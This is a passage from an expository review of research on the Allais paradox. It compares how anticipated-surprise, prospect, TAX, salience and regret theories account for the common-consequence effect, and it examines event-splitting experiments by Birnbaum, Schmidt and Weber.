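Another problem is that the model ignores differences in expected value. A sure $1 and a sure $1 million both score 0, so surprise alone cannot explain why anyone prefers the million. Chan and Toyoizumi therefore restrict the model to options whose expected values are equal or nearly so, and they treat the difference in Allais's problem as negligible, which is hard to accept. The risky option pays $390,000 more on average in both pairs, so its expected value is 39% higher than the safe option's in the high pair and more than four times the safe option's in the low pair.

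The preprint suggests fixing this by adding a first step from nothing to the gamble's expected value, so that each option also gains f(E₀). With r at 1.5 and k at 2.5, the safe option in the high pair then scores 1 and the grouped risky option scores 1.64 − 0.14 = 1.50. The person therefore takes the risky option in both pairs, and the effect disappears. Larger parameters can restore it, but when r is 2, for example, k must be between about 6 and 10, far outside the range that Chan and Toyoizumi consider typical.

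The parameter ranges also rest on thin evidence. Chan and Toyoizumi looked for values of r and k that reproduce the majority choice in a few well-known problems. They did not estimate the values from individuals' choices or compare the model's accuracy with that of other models. The model does not allow for error in people's choices, so it predicts that everyone with the same parameters chooses the option with the higher score, whether the margin is half a point or fifty. Chan and Toyoizumi suggest that people who choose differently may have unusual values of r or k, but checking this would require data on individuals.

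The model also has trouble with losses. When k is above 1, it predicts that people will prefer a sure loss to an even chance of losing twice as much or nothing, but Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to gamble in such cases. Chan and Toyoizumi propose that k might shrink as the expected outcome gets worse, which would solve the problem but add another adjustable quantity.

### The extension to delayed rewards

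The latest version brings expected value in directly. Chan and Toyoizumi (2025), in *A theory of anticipated surprise for understanding risky intertemporal choices*, multiply a gamble's expected value by a correction that depends on its surprise score:

U = E₀ × g(S)

The correction g is above 1 when S is positive and below 1 when S is negative. For negative scores, g is 1/(1 + k₂|S|), where k₂ sets how strongly surprise affects the correction.

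The model is mainly about waiting, and it assumes that a delayed reward has the same small chance of being lost in every period. Each period that passes safely raises the person's expectations a little, so losing the reward later would be more disappointing. The model reproduces the common finding that people are impatient about short delays and more patient about distant ones. It also reproduces people's dislike of not knowing when a reward will arrive, because learning the date adds a stage at which they could be disappointed.

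Event grouping also matters when a reward is both delayed and uncertain. Some experiments have found that uncertainty makes people discount delayed rewards more, and others that it makes them discount less. Chan and Toyoizumi can reproduce either result by changing how events are grouped. Discounting weakens if people resolve the stated risk in a separate stage, and strengthens if they combine that risk with the chance of losing the reward while they wait. They suggest that people combine the risks to simplify the task when they have to price an option, which is harder than choosing or rating one. This is a reasonable guess, but they matched the groupings to experiments whose results were already available, so the agreement is weak evidence for it.

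Chan and Toyoizumi acknowledge that surprise affects U far too strongly in the new formula when prizes are large, because surprise grows faster than the prizes do. Their main remedy is to rescale each gamble's prizes to run from 0 to 1 before calculating the surprise, then convert the result back.

This rescaling undoes the explanation of the Allais paradox. With the parameters they use for simple gambles (k = 3, an exponent of 1.6 and k₂ = 2), prizes in millions and no rescaling, the grouped risky option in the high pair has a U of 0.98. The sure million has a U of 1, so the safe option is narrowly preferred. Rescaling raises the risky option's U to 1.35, which makes it the clear preference. They also propose a partial rescaling, which would give a value in between, but they leave the right amount to future work.

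## Does splitting outcomes remove the effect?

For the marble gambles, cumulative prospect theory predicts that splitting changes nothing. Stripped prospect theory and the surprise model predict that the common-consequence effect disappears, and TAX with its usual parameters predicts that it reverses. An experiment can separate these predictions by giving people the same gambles in merged and split form. In the main experiments of this kind, the ordinary effect almost vanished in split form. Some people then switched in the opposite direction, but it is less clear how common that is.

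### The first event-splitting studies

Research on splitting grew out of tests of regret theory. The theory implies that it matters which prizes the two options give on the same ticket, because people compare what they win with what the other option would have paid. Experimenters tested this by moving prizes to different tickets, and people's choices changed. Researchers called these changes juxtaposition effects.

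Moving prizes to different tickets can also change how often each prize appears in the table. Suppose option A pays $10 on tickets 1–30 and option B pays $7 on tickets 1–50. The table needs separate columns for tickets 1–30, 31–50 and 51–100, so B's $7 appears twice. If B's winning tickets are 31–80 instead, the columns are 1–30, 31–80 and 81–100, and the $7 appears once. If more people choose B in the first table, people might be comparing the options ticket by ticket, or they might just give more weight to a prize they see twice.

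Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects*, tested the two explanations separately. They concluded that the earlier juxtaposition effects were largely event-splitting effects, in which the weight of a prize depends on the number of events that lead to it as well as on their total probability. In a follow-up, *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, Humphrey (1995) gave people either complete or incomplete information, and the results supported the same conclusion.

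Humphrey recounts in a later discussion paper that experiments by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had found people violating transitivity in the way regret theory predicts, and that Starmer and Sugden later proposed event splitting as one alternative explanation for this effect too. If splitting could mimic two other effects, it might also cause violations of independence.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce criticised the early studies because they gave the split and merged versions to different people. A difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals change their answers, or whether some change in the opposite direction. Later experiments therefore gave both versions to the same people.

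### Birnbaum's dissection

Birnbaum's 2004 experiment applied this design to Allais's problem. *Test Birnbaum 2004*, a set of worked examples for the programming language R, reproduces its gambles. One series used the marble gambles, with prizes of $2, $40 and $98, and included both the merged and split forms of the $2 pair and the $98 pair. It also included a choice between a sure $40, shown as three branches, and a gamble with 10 marbles for $98, 80 for $40 and 10 for $2. A parallel series used prizes of $7, $50 and $100. The colored-ball problem that Chan and Toyoizumi modeled comes from the last two choices in this parallel series. Different versions of the same choice were several questions apart in the list.

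Birnbaum found that the usual Allais effect came from failures of coalescing. When the gambles were presented in split form, people violated independence in the opposite direction. About half of people, or slightly more, chose the sure $40.

A companion study, also from 2004, shows how strongly splitting can affect choices. Birnbaum gave 3,440 participants several problems, including one in which about 70% of undergraduates had chosen a plainly worse urn in earlier work. Splitting the better urn's 90 tickets for $96 into 85 and 5, and the worse urn's 10 tickets for $12 into 5 and 5, gives both urns four branches with matching numbers of tickets. Most people chose the worse urn before the split and the better one after it. This happened in all 12 combinations of format and wording, which included pie charts, counts of tickets and written-out lists of equally likely prizes. The format made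 little difference.

Neither result shows how much of the switching came from careless mistakes. The 2004 dissection did not allow for people making more of these mistakes on some choices than on others.

### Separating preferences from slips

People often answer the same question differently the second time. Birnbaum describes a study in which participants made the marble choices twice, with a short task in between. For the $2 pair, 31% of the answers changed, and for the $98 pair, 20% did. If people are this inconsistent about a single choice, some will seem to violate expected utility across two choices even though their preferences don't.

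Comparing how many people switch in Allais's direction with how many switch in the opposite one can mislead, as Birnbaum and colleagues show with an invented example. Of 100 people, 23 choose the risky option in the first choice and the safe one in the second, and 11 do the reverse, a statistically significant difference. Yet everyone could still obey expected utility. If 80% truly prefer the risky option in both choices and 20% the safe one, and people make mistakes 10% of the time in the first choice and 30% in the second, the expected numbers are exactly 23 and 11. If mistakes are instead equally common in both choices, at 15%, the same data imply that 17% of people truly switch. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart if each person makes each choice only once.

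The true-and-error model solves this by asking each question at least twice. Let p be the share of people who truly prefer the risky option and e the chance that an answer is a slip. A person can answer "risky" and then "safe" in two ways. They may prefer the risky option and slip the second time, or prefer the safe option and slip the first time. The probability of this pattern is

p(1 − e)e + (1 − p)e(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

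The share p drops out, so e can be estimated from the rate of changed answers without assuming anything about what people prefer. The reverse pattern has the same probability, so comparing the rates of the two patterns is a way to check the model. If 31% of people change their answer in either direction, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.31, and e is about 0.19. If 20% do, e is about 0.11.

Once the slip rate e is known, the share p of people who truly prefer the risky option can be calculated from the share of risky answers, which is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. For two different choices, the model estimates the share of people who truly have each of four patterns: safe–safe, risky–risky, risky–safe and safe–risky. Each choice has its own slip rate. Asking both choices twice can produce 16 combinations of answers, and the model has only five free parameters, so the data can show it to be wrong. Researchers then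 set the shares of risky–safe and safe–risky to zero, as expected utility requires, and see how much worse the model fits.

The method assumes that people's true preferences stay fixed during the session and that their errors are independent. A participant who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it will look more certain than they are. The experiments included other tasks or many other choices between repetitions to try to limit this.

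### The Fullerton studies

*Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form* reports two studies in which Birnbaum and the economist Ulrich Schmidt used this method with two groups of students at California State University, Fullerton, 104 in Study 1 and 107 in Study 2. The students chose between urns on a computer and repeated the whole task after about 20 minutes of other work. Three randomly selected participants played one of their chosen gambles for real money. The prizes were slightly different in Study 2.

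The design had six choices, each in merged and split form. In all six, 20 marbles were at stake. The safe urn paid $40 on all of them, and the risky urn paid $98 on ten and $2 on ten. The other 80 marbles paid the same in both urns, and only these shared prizes varied from choice to choice. Under expected utility, a person should therefore choose safe every time or risky every time. The table gives the estimated share of people who truly preferred the risky urn, with Study 1 first and Study 2 second:

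| What the 80 shared marbles paid | Merged form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
| $2 on all 80 | 64%, 69% | 40%, 37% |
| $40 on all 80 | 60%, 61% | 61%, 59% |
| $98 on all 80 | 16%, 9% | 62%, 53% |
| $40 on 40, $2 on 40 | 80%, 88% | 38%, 44% |
| $98 on 40, $40 on 40 | 43%, 40% | 38%, 38% |
| $98 on 40, $2 on 40 | 9%, 10% | 34%, 29% |

In the $2 pair, 59% of choices in Study 1 and 66% in Study 2 were risky when outcomes were merged. Splitting the outcomes reduced these figures to 42% and 40%. In the $98 pair, splitting raised the share of risky choices from 25% to 60% in Study 1 and from 17% to 47% in Study 2. Under cumulative prospect theory, splitting should make no difference except through response errors.

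Splitting also made people more consistent across the six choices. The gap between the highest and lowest estimated shares fell from 71 points in merged form to 28 in split form in Study 1, and from 79 to 30 in Study 2. So splitting removed more than half of the variation that expected utility forbids, but a good deal remained.

The individual patterns show the common-consequence effect more clearly. In merged form, an estimated 48% of people in Study 1 and 65% in Study 2 truly preferred the risky option in the $2 pair and the safe option in the $98 pair. Almost nobody had the opposite pattern. Comparing the fourth and sixth rows of the table, where 40 shared marbles change from $40 to $98, gave even larger effects of 67% and 74%. Slips cannot account for these results. The model fitted all four sets of answers well when it allowed true switching. Without switching, its measure of misfit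 was above 300 each time, and a value above about 9 would have been enough to reject expected utility.

In split form, the share of people who switched from risky in the $2 pair to safe in the $98 pair dropped to 6% in Study 1 and 11% in Study 2. A new group, 25% of Study 1 and 17% of Study 2, preferred safe in the $2 pair and risky in the $98 pair. TAX predicts this reversal, and stripped prospect theory rules it out.

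The evidence for a reversal is much stronger in Study 1 than in Study 2, where the imbalance is small (17% against 11%). The split $98 pair in Study 2 is also hard to interpret. Only 47% of the actual answers were risky. The table's estimate of 53% comes from fitting that choice alone, while fitting it jointly with the $2 pair gives 44%. So only Study 1 clearly shows a majority for the risky urn. In the comparison that changes 40 shared marbles from $40 to $98, the split form produced no reversal. Nobody switched in Study 1, and 7% of participants in Study 2 still showed the usual effect.

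The effect of splitting depends on how the gambles are split. Birnbaum and Schmidt also presented the last choice in the table in a version designed to favor the safe urn, dividing the safe urn's $98 branch and the risky urn's $2 branch into more pieces. In this version, 17% of participants preferred the risky urn in Study 1 and 16% in Study 2, about half the shares for canonical split form.

### The Kiel experiment

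Birnbaum and colleagues had reported a weaker result from the 54 Kiel students whose choices Glöckner and colleagues later reanalysed. The students answered 176 questions in four booklets, and four of the tests were common-consequence problems. The experimenters described violations in split form as "reversed, insignificant or unsystematic". Birnbaum and Schmidt contrasted this with the convincing violations in their own results.

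The two sets of results are closer than these descriptions suggest. In the table, the "usual pattern" is risky in the first choice and safe in the second, and the "opposite pattern" is the reverse. All figures are estimated true shares:

| Shared prize that changed | Usual pattern, merged | Usual pattern, split | Opposite pattern, merged | Opposite pattern, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fullerton Study 1: 80 marbles, $2 to $98 | 48% | 6% | 0% | 25% |
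| Fullerton Study 2: same change | 65% | 11% | 3% | 17% |
| Fullerton Study 1: 40 marbles, $40 to $98 | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fullerton Study 2: same change | 74% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Kiel: 40 tickets, €0 to €44 | 30% | 0% | 2% | 20% |
| Kiel: 89 tickets, €0 to €16 | 10% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Kiel: 80 tickets, €0 to €19 | 16% | 0% | 21% | 24% |
| Kiel: 10 tickets, €21 to €42 | 29% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Both laboratories found that the usual pattern nearly disappears when outcomes are split. Both found the opposite pattern in about a fifth to a quarter of people in some tests, but not in others. The reversal in two of the four Kiel tests was as large as in the Fullerton tests.

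The other two Kiel tests had little chance of showing a reversal, because changing the shared prize can only switch people who are close to indifferent, and few were. In the split version with 89 shared tickets, which has Allais's own probabilities, 84% of people chose the risky gamble both times, probably because the larger prize was double the smaller one. In the version with 10 shared tickets, 80% chose the safe one both times.

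Prize sizes do not explain everything, though. Two changes to the split gambles had the same probabilities in both laboratories. When 80% of the draws changed from the lowest prize to the middle one, the share preferring the risky gamble rose in both, from 40% to 61% and from 37% to 59% at Fullerton, and from 25% to 49% at Kiel. When 40% of the draws changed from the lowest prize to the highest, the share rose from 28% to 48% at Kiel but fell from 40% to 34% and from 37% to 29% at Fullerton.

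The prizes at Kiel were about half as large as those at Fullerton, and the lowest was nothing instead of $2. The Kiel booklets listed prizes from lowest to highest, while the Fullerton screens listed colored marbles from the best prize down. Half of the Kiel students saw only one form within each booklet. Any of these differences might matter, and neither experiment varied them. The Kiel estimates also come from a small sample, in which 20% is 11 people. So although the usual effect disappears in split form, the direction of the leftover effect remains uncertain.

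A further Kiel test is hard to explain by probability weighting. The safe option had a 2% chance of €15 and the risky option a 1% chance of €33. Each also had a 25% chance of €60. The test then changed the shared €60 to €33, which in merged form combined with the risky option's other €33 into a single 26% branch. Cumulative prospect theory predicts the same preference both times, because the shared prize is the best one in each option before and after the change. However, 52% of people switched from risky to safe when the outcomes were merged, while none did when they were split.

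Birnbaum and colleagues also list 15 ways of displaying gambles that researchers have tried, including pie charts, histograms and tables that match tickets to prizes. None reduced violations of coalescing to a level consistent with cumulative prospect theory.

### Results that the models missed

With its usual parameters, TAX predicted the majority choice in nine of the 13 versions in the Fullerton studies. In each of the other four, people tended to choose the gamble with three different prizes over one with fewer.

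TAX fails to predict the choice between a sure $40 and the gamble on $98, $40 or $2. It values the gamble at $30.60, but 60% of people preferred the gamble, and splitting the sure $40 did not change this. The surprise model also predicts the sure $40, since the gamble scores about −51 against 0. TAX also fails on the last choice in the table of six, where the safe urn pays $98, $40 or $2 and the risky urn pays $98 or $2. It values the merged forms at about $30.70 and $34.00 respectively, yet roughly 90% preferred the safe urn.

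A more curved utility function would not solve the problem, because the two errors are in opposite directions. With a square-root function, TAX favors the safe urn in the second case, but it also makes the sure $40 in the first case even more attractive. The pattern also conflicts with Bernheim and Sprenger's report that people dislike gambles with many outcomes.

Stripped prospect theory correctly predicts the majority in both merged choices. Under the 1992 weighting curve, a gamble with more branches tends to have more total weight, so the three-prize gamble is worth 26.5 on the value function's scale, against 25.7 for the sure $40. In the other choice, the safe urn is worth 28.3 and the risky one 24.6. With these parameters, the theory correctly predicts five of the six merged majorities and TAX predicts four, although three of the theory's six margins are very narrow. But stripped prospect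 theory must predict the same option in all six split choices, and in Study 1 the majority chose safe in four of them and risky in two.

Splitting both ends of a gamble equally changed little, even with more than four branches. Against an even chance of $98 or $2, 64% of participants in Study 1 and 63% in Study 2 took a sure $40. When the gamble had eight branches, four for each prize, the figures were 60% and 62%. Splitting only one end changed some choices. When a 70% chance of $98 appeared as three branches, the share choosing a sure $50 over the gamble fell from 41% to 33% in Study 1 and from 43% to 36% in Study 2. When the 30% chance of $2 appeared as three branches, the share choosing the sure $50 rose from 41% to 46% in Study 1 and did not change in Study 2.

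In another question, both urns offered a 90% chance of $98 and a 10% chance of $2, but one had its $2 branch split and the other its $98 branch. The urn with the split $98 branch got 56% of the answers in Study 1 and 58% in Study 2. This preference is in the direction TAX predicts, but it is weak, so splitting a branch seems to shift choices slightly more often than it creates strong preferences.

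When the experimenters split the sure $40 into three branches, 11% of participants in Study 1 moved away from it and 9% moved towards it. In Study 2, the figures were 3% and 8%. Meginniss's entropy formula could fit these results if some people like entropy and others dislike it, but splitting would then have no single effect on how people view certainty.

### What each theory can explain

Expected utility fails by a wide margin in merged form and by less in split form, where 0 to 31% of people violate it across the eight common-consequence tests above. If one can accept errors of that size, it is a reasonable approximation for split problems of this kind. This fits the finding of Glöckner and colleagues that the weighting curve is almost straight for split gambles.

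Splitting changes choices that cumulative prospect theory predicts will stay the same, and changing the shared prize moves split choices in the wrong direction for an inverse-S curve. Birnbaum and colleagues consider applying the theory only to gambles in canonical split form, and find that the weaker independence conditions it depends on do hold there. But the theory would then no longer explain the Allais paradox, because the usual effect appears in merged gambles. Fitting the reversals as well would mean dropping the inverse-S curve, which is how the theory explained that effect.

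Stripped prospect theory, the sampling model and Meginniss's entropy formula all correctly attribute the ordinary effect to merging. But they also predict no change across the split choices. The reversals and the 28- to 30-point gap between the highest and lowest shares are evidence against that prediction. If the reversals turn out to depend on small features of the display, the problem for these models would be limited.

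TAX best predicts the direction of the results, because it is the only one of these theories whose usual parameters predict both that splitting changes choices and that it reverses the effect. Those parameters came from earlier data, so TAX predicted the Fullerton reversal before the experiment. It fails in choices where one option has more distinct prizes, and it mispredicts the size of the reversal, which was absent in some tests. The parameters estimated by Kellen and colleagues imply no reversal, which is consistent with the tests in which the effect vanished.

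The surprise model correctly predicts that people favor the safe urn in the split $2 pair. With the parameters used earlier, it also predicts a preference for the safe urn in the split $98 pair, but 62% of Study 1 participants preferred the risky urn there. The experimenters did not ask people which outcomes they grouped mentally, so the Fullerton data can't show whether mental grouping plays any part.

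These tests show more about merging than about Allais's own problem. Allais raised the shared prize only to the middle prize, and in the two versions closest to his, with sure amounts of $40 or €19, the usual effect barely appeared even in merged form, so there was little for splitting to remove. At Fullerton, the share preferring the risky option went from 64% to 60% and from 69% to 61%. At Kiel, 16% switched in Allais's direction and 21% in the other. The clearest evidence for merging therefore comes from versions in which the shared prize rises to the highest one. Birnbaum and Schmidt note that with very large prizes, as in Allais's original, most people take the sure thing. In an experiment on the Allais paradox itself, Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, found that splitting eliminated the effect, even when the split did not make the shared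 outcome stand out.

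## Does splitting work by making the shared outcome easier to see?

Splitting Allais's low pair into branches of 10%, 1% and 89% changes two things. It changes how many branches lead to each prize, which is what matters in stripped prospect theory and TAX. It also puts an 89% chance of nothing in the same place in both options, so it is easy to see that this branch doesn't affect the choice. Perhaps people ignore the shared branch once they notice it, and compare what is left. Savage corrected himself in roughly this way, and his ticket table both splits the branches and lines them up. On this reading, the effect disappears in split form because the display makes the shared branch easy to cancel, and the weights of the branches have little to do with it.

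### Comparing the options event by event

In regret theory (Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, 1982) and salience theory (Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, 2012), an option's value depends partly on how it compares with the alternative. In salience theory, people focus most on the events in which the two options pay very different amounts.

For both theories it matters whether the two options pay out on the same events. In the low pair of the 2,400 problem, the risky option is a 33% chance of 2,500 and the safe option a 34% chance of 2,400. If one ticket settles both options, as in Savage's lottery, there are three possible events. If each option has its own draw, there are four:

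| | Chance | Risky option pays | Safe option pays | Salience rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 1% | 0 | 2,400 | 1 |
| | 33% | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2 |
| | 66% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Separate draws | 21.8% | 2,500 | 0 | 1 |
| | 22.8% | 0 | 2,400 | 2 |
| | 11.2% | 2,500 | 2,400 | 3 |
| | 44.2% | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An event ranks as more salient when the gap between its two prizes is wider. For a given gap, it ranks as less salient when both prizes are larger, and an event that pays the same under both options ranks as the least salient. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, use these ranks to work out when salience theory produces the common-consequence effect. An event with probability p and rank r gets a weight proportional to p × δ^r, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the person uses the true probabilities, and lower values shift weight toward the more salient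 events.

Suppose people value money in proportion to its amount. With one draw, the risky option gains 100 in 33% of cases and loses 2,400 in 1% of cases, and the loss is more salient. People take the safe option if 33δ is less than 24, which means δ is below 0.73. The high pair has the same events, except that the 66% event now pays 2,400 under both options. That event still adds nothing to the difference between the options, so each person makes the same choice in both pairs and there is no common-consequence effect.

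With separate draws, the high pair stays as it was, because the sure 2,400 involves no draw. The low pair changes completely. The most salient event is now the one in which the risky option pays 2,500 and the safe option pays nothing. The risky option's advantage is proportional to

544.5 − 546.7δ + 11.2δ²

which is positive for every δ up to 1. Someone with δ below 0.73 therefore takes the safe option in the high pair and the risky option in the low pair, and shows the effect.

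Regret theory predicts the same result in a different way. It compares the options event by event and adds up the differences, after applying a function that gives large differences disproportionate weight. If that function raises the size of each difference to the power 1.5 and keeps its sign, the risky option scores 330 − 1,176 = −846 with one draw, in both the high pair and the low pair. With separate draws, its score in the low pair is +553. So the effect again appears only with separate draws.

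Splitting alone has no effect in salience theory or regret theory, because a 20% chance of $40 is the same set of events whether one line or two lines describe it. In the marble experiments, each urn was a separate gamble and a person who was paid drew from only one, so drawing one of the 80 marbles worth $2 in one urn was not the same event as drawing one of the 80 in the other. The two theories can explain the effect of splitting only if people treat matching lines as shared events.

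### Minimal and transparent frames

The economists Jonathan Leland, Mark Schneider and Nathaniel Wilcox make something close to that assumption, based on how the choice is displayed. They distinguish a minimal frame, in which each option has as few branches as possible, from a transparent frame, in which the branches are split until the options have the same probability in each position. The transparent frame makes whatever the options share easy to see. They propose that people compare the options position by position, prize against prize and probability against probability, and give too much weight to the differences that stand out.

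In the minimal frame of Allais's low pair, the reader compares $5 million with $1 million, and 10% with 11%. The prizes differ greatly and the chances only slightly, so the risky option looks better. The transparent frame has three positions, with chances of 10%, 1% and 89% that are the same for both options. The first position favors the risky option by $4 million, the second favors the safe option by $1 million, and the third is a tie. The second position separately shows the 1% chance that the risky option pays nothing while the safe option pays $1 million. The minimal frame includes that chance in the risky option's "90% chance of $0".

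Making the shared outcome easier to see is an appealing explanation of why Savage changed his mind. But the transparent frame of Allais's problem is also its canonical split form, so stripped prospect theory and TAX predict the same shift towards the safe option. To tell these explanations apart, we need displays that make the shared outcome easy to see without splitting, or that split without making it easier to see.

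### Do people who see the argument accept it?

The early display experiments did not separate the effect of splitting from the effect of making the shared outcome easier to see. Weber counts Keller (1985), Carlin (1990) and Slovic and Tversky (1974) among the studies in which split branches, or formats that amount to splitting, reduced violations of expected utility. The exception on Weber's list is Moskowitz (1974), who compared several displays of the same problem and found that the format made no difference. After people in that study discussed the problem with each other, their choices moved towards expected utility, although a sizeable share kept to Allais's pattern.

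Other experiments gave people Savage's reasoning directly. If the common-consequence effect occurs only because people overlook the shared outcome, pointing it out should remove the effect. Kenneth MacCrimmon tried this in 1968 with business executives. They read prepared answers for and against the sure-thing principle, then discussed them with the experimenter, and by the end they had moved towards the principle. But an interviewer who explains an argument can easily end up advocating it. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with a written argument and a second round of choices. People who had violated the principle read an argument for obeying it, and people who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's choices. In the second round, 17 of the 29 participants chose Allais's pattern.

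Slovic and Tversky then changed the order of the test, asking new participants to rate both arguments before choosing anything. The ratings tended to favor Allais's argument, while the choices clearly favored expected utility. They had no explanation for the conflict, and it is hard to draw a firm conclusion from such small groups making imaginary choices.

A later test at the University of Osnabrück had 147 participants and real payments. It displayed the options as a strip of 100 numbered tickets, with tickets 26 to 100 paying the same under both options. Before reading any argument, 60 people violated the sure-thing principle, about equally in the two directions, so there was no systematic common-consequence effect. That is what one would expect from a display that both splits and aligns the branches, although the effect is fragile and could be absent for other reasons. Of the 60 people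 who then read Savage's argument, 32 were persuaded by it, and 31 of the 87 who read Allais's argument adopted his pattern. Afterward, 50 people violated the principle in Allais's direction and 11 in the other.

About half of those who violated the principle changed their minds when shown that the shared tickets make no difference, and more than a third of those who had obeyed it were persuaded to abandon it. Many people can see the shared outcome and still think it matters. The effect is therefore less likely to be just an oversight, but a split display may still work by drawing attention to what the options share.

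### Splitting one option at a time

A better test is to vary how clearly the splitting shows the shared outcome. In a 2007 experiment that Weber describes, Birnbaum did part of this by splitting only one of the two options in the low pair.

Splitting only the risky option gives it branches of 10%, 1% and 89%, against 11% and 89% for the safe option. Both options then have an 89% branch with the lowest prize, so the shared outcome is easy to see, yet the common-consequence effect remained. Splitting only the safe option gives it branches of 10%, 1% and 89%, against 10% and 90% for the risky option. The risky option then has no matching 89% branch, yet the effect disappeared. If splitting worked by making the shared outcome easier to see, the effect should have disappeared in the first case and remained in the second.

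Stripped prospect theory predicts this correctly, at least for gambles with Allais's probabilities and a lowest prize of nothing. Splitting a chance of $0 cannot change the value of the risky option, because $0 has no value whatever its weight. Splitting the 11% chance raises its weight, which makes the safe option more attractive. (If the lowest prize is above zero, splitting it makes the risky option slightly better, so the contrast should be even larger.) TAX does less well, because it predicts a larger effect from splitting the risky option. With its usual parameters, the large prize has to be worth 1.06 times the small one before a person takes the risky option in the merged low pair. That figure rises to 1.46 when only the risky option is split, and to 1.31 when only the safe option is.

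Each of these displays still allows an easy comparison, since the safe-only split leaves a 10% branch in both options. Weber therefore designed a split in which no branches match across the options.

### Weber's hiding split

Weber's second experiment had 174 undergraduates at Rutgers University, who took part online for a psychology course. The smaller prize was $25,000, and the larger prize, X, varied. There were three displays:

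| Display | High pair: safe option | Low pair: safe option | Low pair: risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | $25,000 for sure | 11%: $25,000; 89%: $0 | 10%: X; 90%: $0 |
| Exposing split | 10%, 89% and 1%: $25,000 each | 10% and 1%: $25,000 each; 89%: $0 | 10%: X; 1% and 89%: $0 each |
| Hiding split | As in the exposing split | 5% and 6%: $25,000 each; 89%: $0 | 10%: X; 45% and 45%: $0 each |

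The risky option in the high pair always had its usual branches of 10%, 89% and 1%. In the low pair of the hiding split, the two options had no branch probabilities in common.

Most experiments on the effect ask for a single choice in each pair. Weber points out that a person who takes the risky option in the high pair may be even keener on it in the low pair, but a single choice can't show this. If a split removes the usual switch, the effect may have disappeared, or people's general attitude to risk may have changed so that the switch now happens at other prizes. Weber instead estimated the value of X at which each person found the two options equally good. Over five choices, the computer raised X if the person took the safe option and lowered it if they took the risky one, halving the range each time. Two further choices, with X slightly above and slightly below the estimate, checked the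 answer. Anyone who failed the check started again, up to three times, after which the answer was discarded. This removed 94 of 870 answers.

A more cautious person needs a larger X. Expected utility requires the same X in both pairs, and the common-consequence effect shows up as a larger X in the high pair.

| | Unsplit | Exposing split | Hiding split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average X in the high pair | $49,007 | $42,652 | $42,652 |
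| Average X in the low pair | $33,275 | $39,950 | $45,024 |
| Average effect per person | $14,866 | $2,498 | −$2,438 |
| People who showed the usual effect | 44% | 30% | 28% |
| People who showed the opposite | 12% | 22% | 38% |
| People consistent with expected utility | 44% | 49% | 35% |

(The average effect is not exactly the difference between the two averages above it, because it includes only people with valid answers in both pairs.)

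The effect was large in the unsplit display, but Weber could not distinguish it from zero in either split display. The split that hid the shared outcome worked at least as well as the one that exposed it, and may have worked better. The difference between the two splits was not significant in Weber's main comparison (p = 0.09), but it was in a second, rank-based test. The paper prints the p-value of the rank-based test as 0.15, which must be a typo, since the reported statistic corresponds to about 0.015.

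Weber acknowledges a gap in this design. Both split displays used the same version of the high pair, in which the safe option's branches of 10%, 89% and 1% line up with those of the risky option. People may have noticed the shared outcome there, and this alone may have brought the two answers together. The averages suggest otherwise. If the hiding low pair is compared with the unsplit high pair instead, neither display exposes the shared outcome. X is then $49,007 in the high pair and $45,024 in the low pair, a gap of about $4,000, compared with about $15,700 for the unsplit display. So splitting the low pair in a way that hides the shared outcome removes roughly three quarters of the effect. The exposing split of the low pair, also compared with the unsplit high pair, removes only about two fifths.

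This is the strongest evidence against the visibility reading. It also gives the weighting theories a harder test than a yes-or-no choice, because each of them implies a definite value of X. The figures below come from the theories' formulas, with the 1992 parameters for both versions of prospect theory and the usual ones for TAX:

| Size of the effect | Unsplit | Exposing split | Hiding split |
|---|---|---|---|
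| Observed by Weber | $14,900 | $2,500 | −$2,400 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | $12,500 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Stripped prospect theory | $16,800 | $0 | −$5,500 |
| TAX | $78,600 | $60,200 | $49,300 |

Cumulative prospect theory predicts the unsplit effect well but fails after splitting, because its predictions don't change when outcomes are split. Stripped prospect theory does surprisingly well, and even gets the sign right for the hiding split, because chances of 5% and 6% have a larger combined weight than chances of 10% and 1%. Stripped prospect theory also explains why X fell in the high pair when the sure $25,000 was split, whereas TAX predicts that this split has no effect.

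Weber interprets the results as support for both TAX and original prospect theory. TAX puts the three displays in the right order, but with its usual parameters it predicts that the effect only shrinks. The effects it predicts are also far too large because it gives too much weight to a 1% chance of nothing. Some of the gap may come from the method, since many people refused the risky option in the unsplit high pair even at the highest X offered, so their answers understate the X they would have wanted. But that can't explain why the effect vanishes entirely.

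The hiding split counts against the anticipated surprise model, which predicts the same choices here as in the merged low pair. With the parameters that reproduce Allais's pattern, the model predicts that people take the risky option for any X above $25,000. But X rose by almost $12,000 compared with the unsplit display. The model could still explain this result if people grouped the 10% chance of winning with one of the 45% chances of nothing, but it is hard to see why anyone would treat a 45% chance as a remote possibility. It seems more likely that something other than mental grouping of unlikely events changed these choices.

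### Counting the ways to win

Weber also offers an explanation that would be compatible with every theory of the paradox. The split safe option has two lines that win and one that loses, while the split risky option has one that wins and two that lose. If the overall chances of winning look much the same, as 10% and 11% do, people may just pick the option with more ways to win and fewer ways to lose, without weighing prizes and probabilities. Splitting would then bypass the process that normally produces the paradox, so the paradox's disappearance would not be evidence about that process. Cumulative prospect theory could still correctly describe how people choose when no such shortcut is available.

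Other research suggests that people notice how many ways there are to win or lose, so the idea deserves to be taken seriously. But Weber's own data count against the strict version, in which people only count lines. Someone doing that would take the safe option whatever the size of X, and the procedure would record the highest X on offer. In the split displays, few answers were at the top of the range and many were at the bottom, so people were evidently still responding to the prize.

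Birnbaum's one-sided splits also fit the rule poorly. Splitting only the risky option gives it two ways to lose instead of one, which should have pushed people towards the safe option, yet the effect remained. At most, the part of the rule about winning seems to hold.

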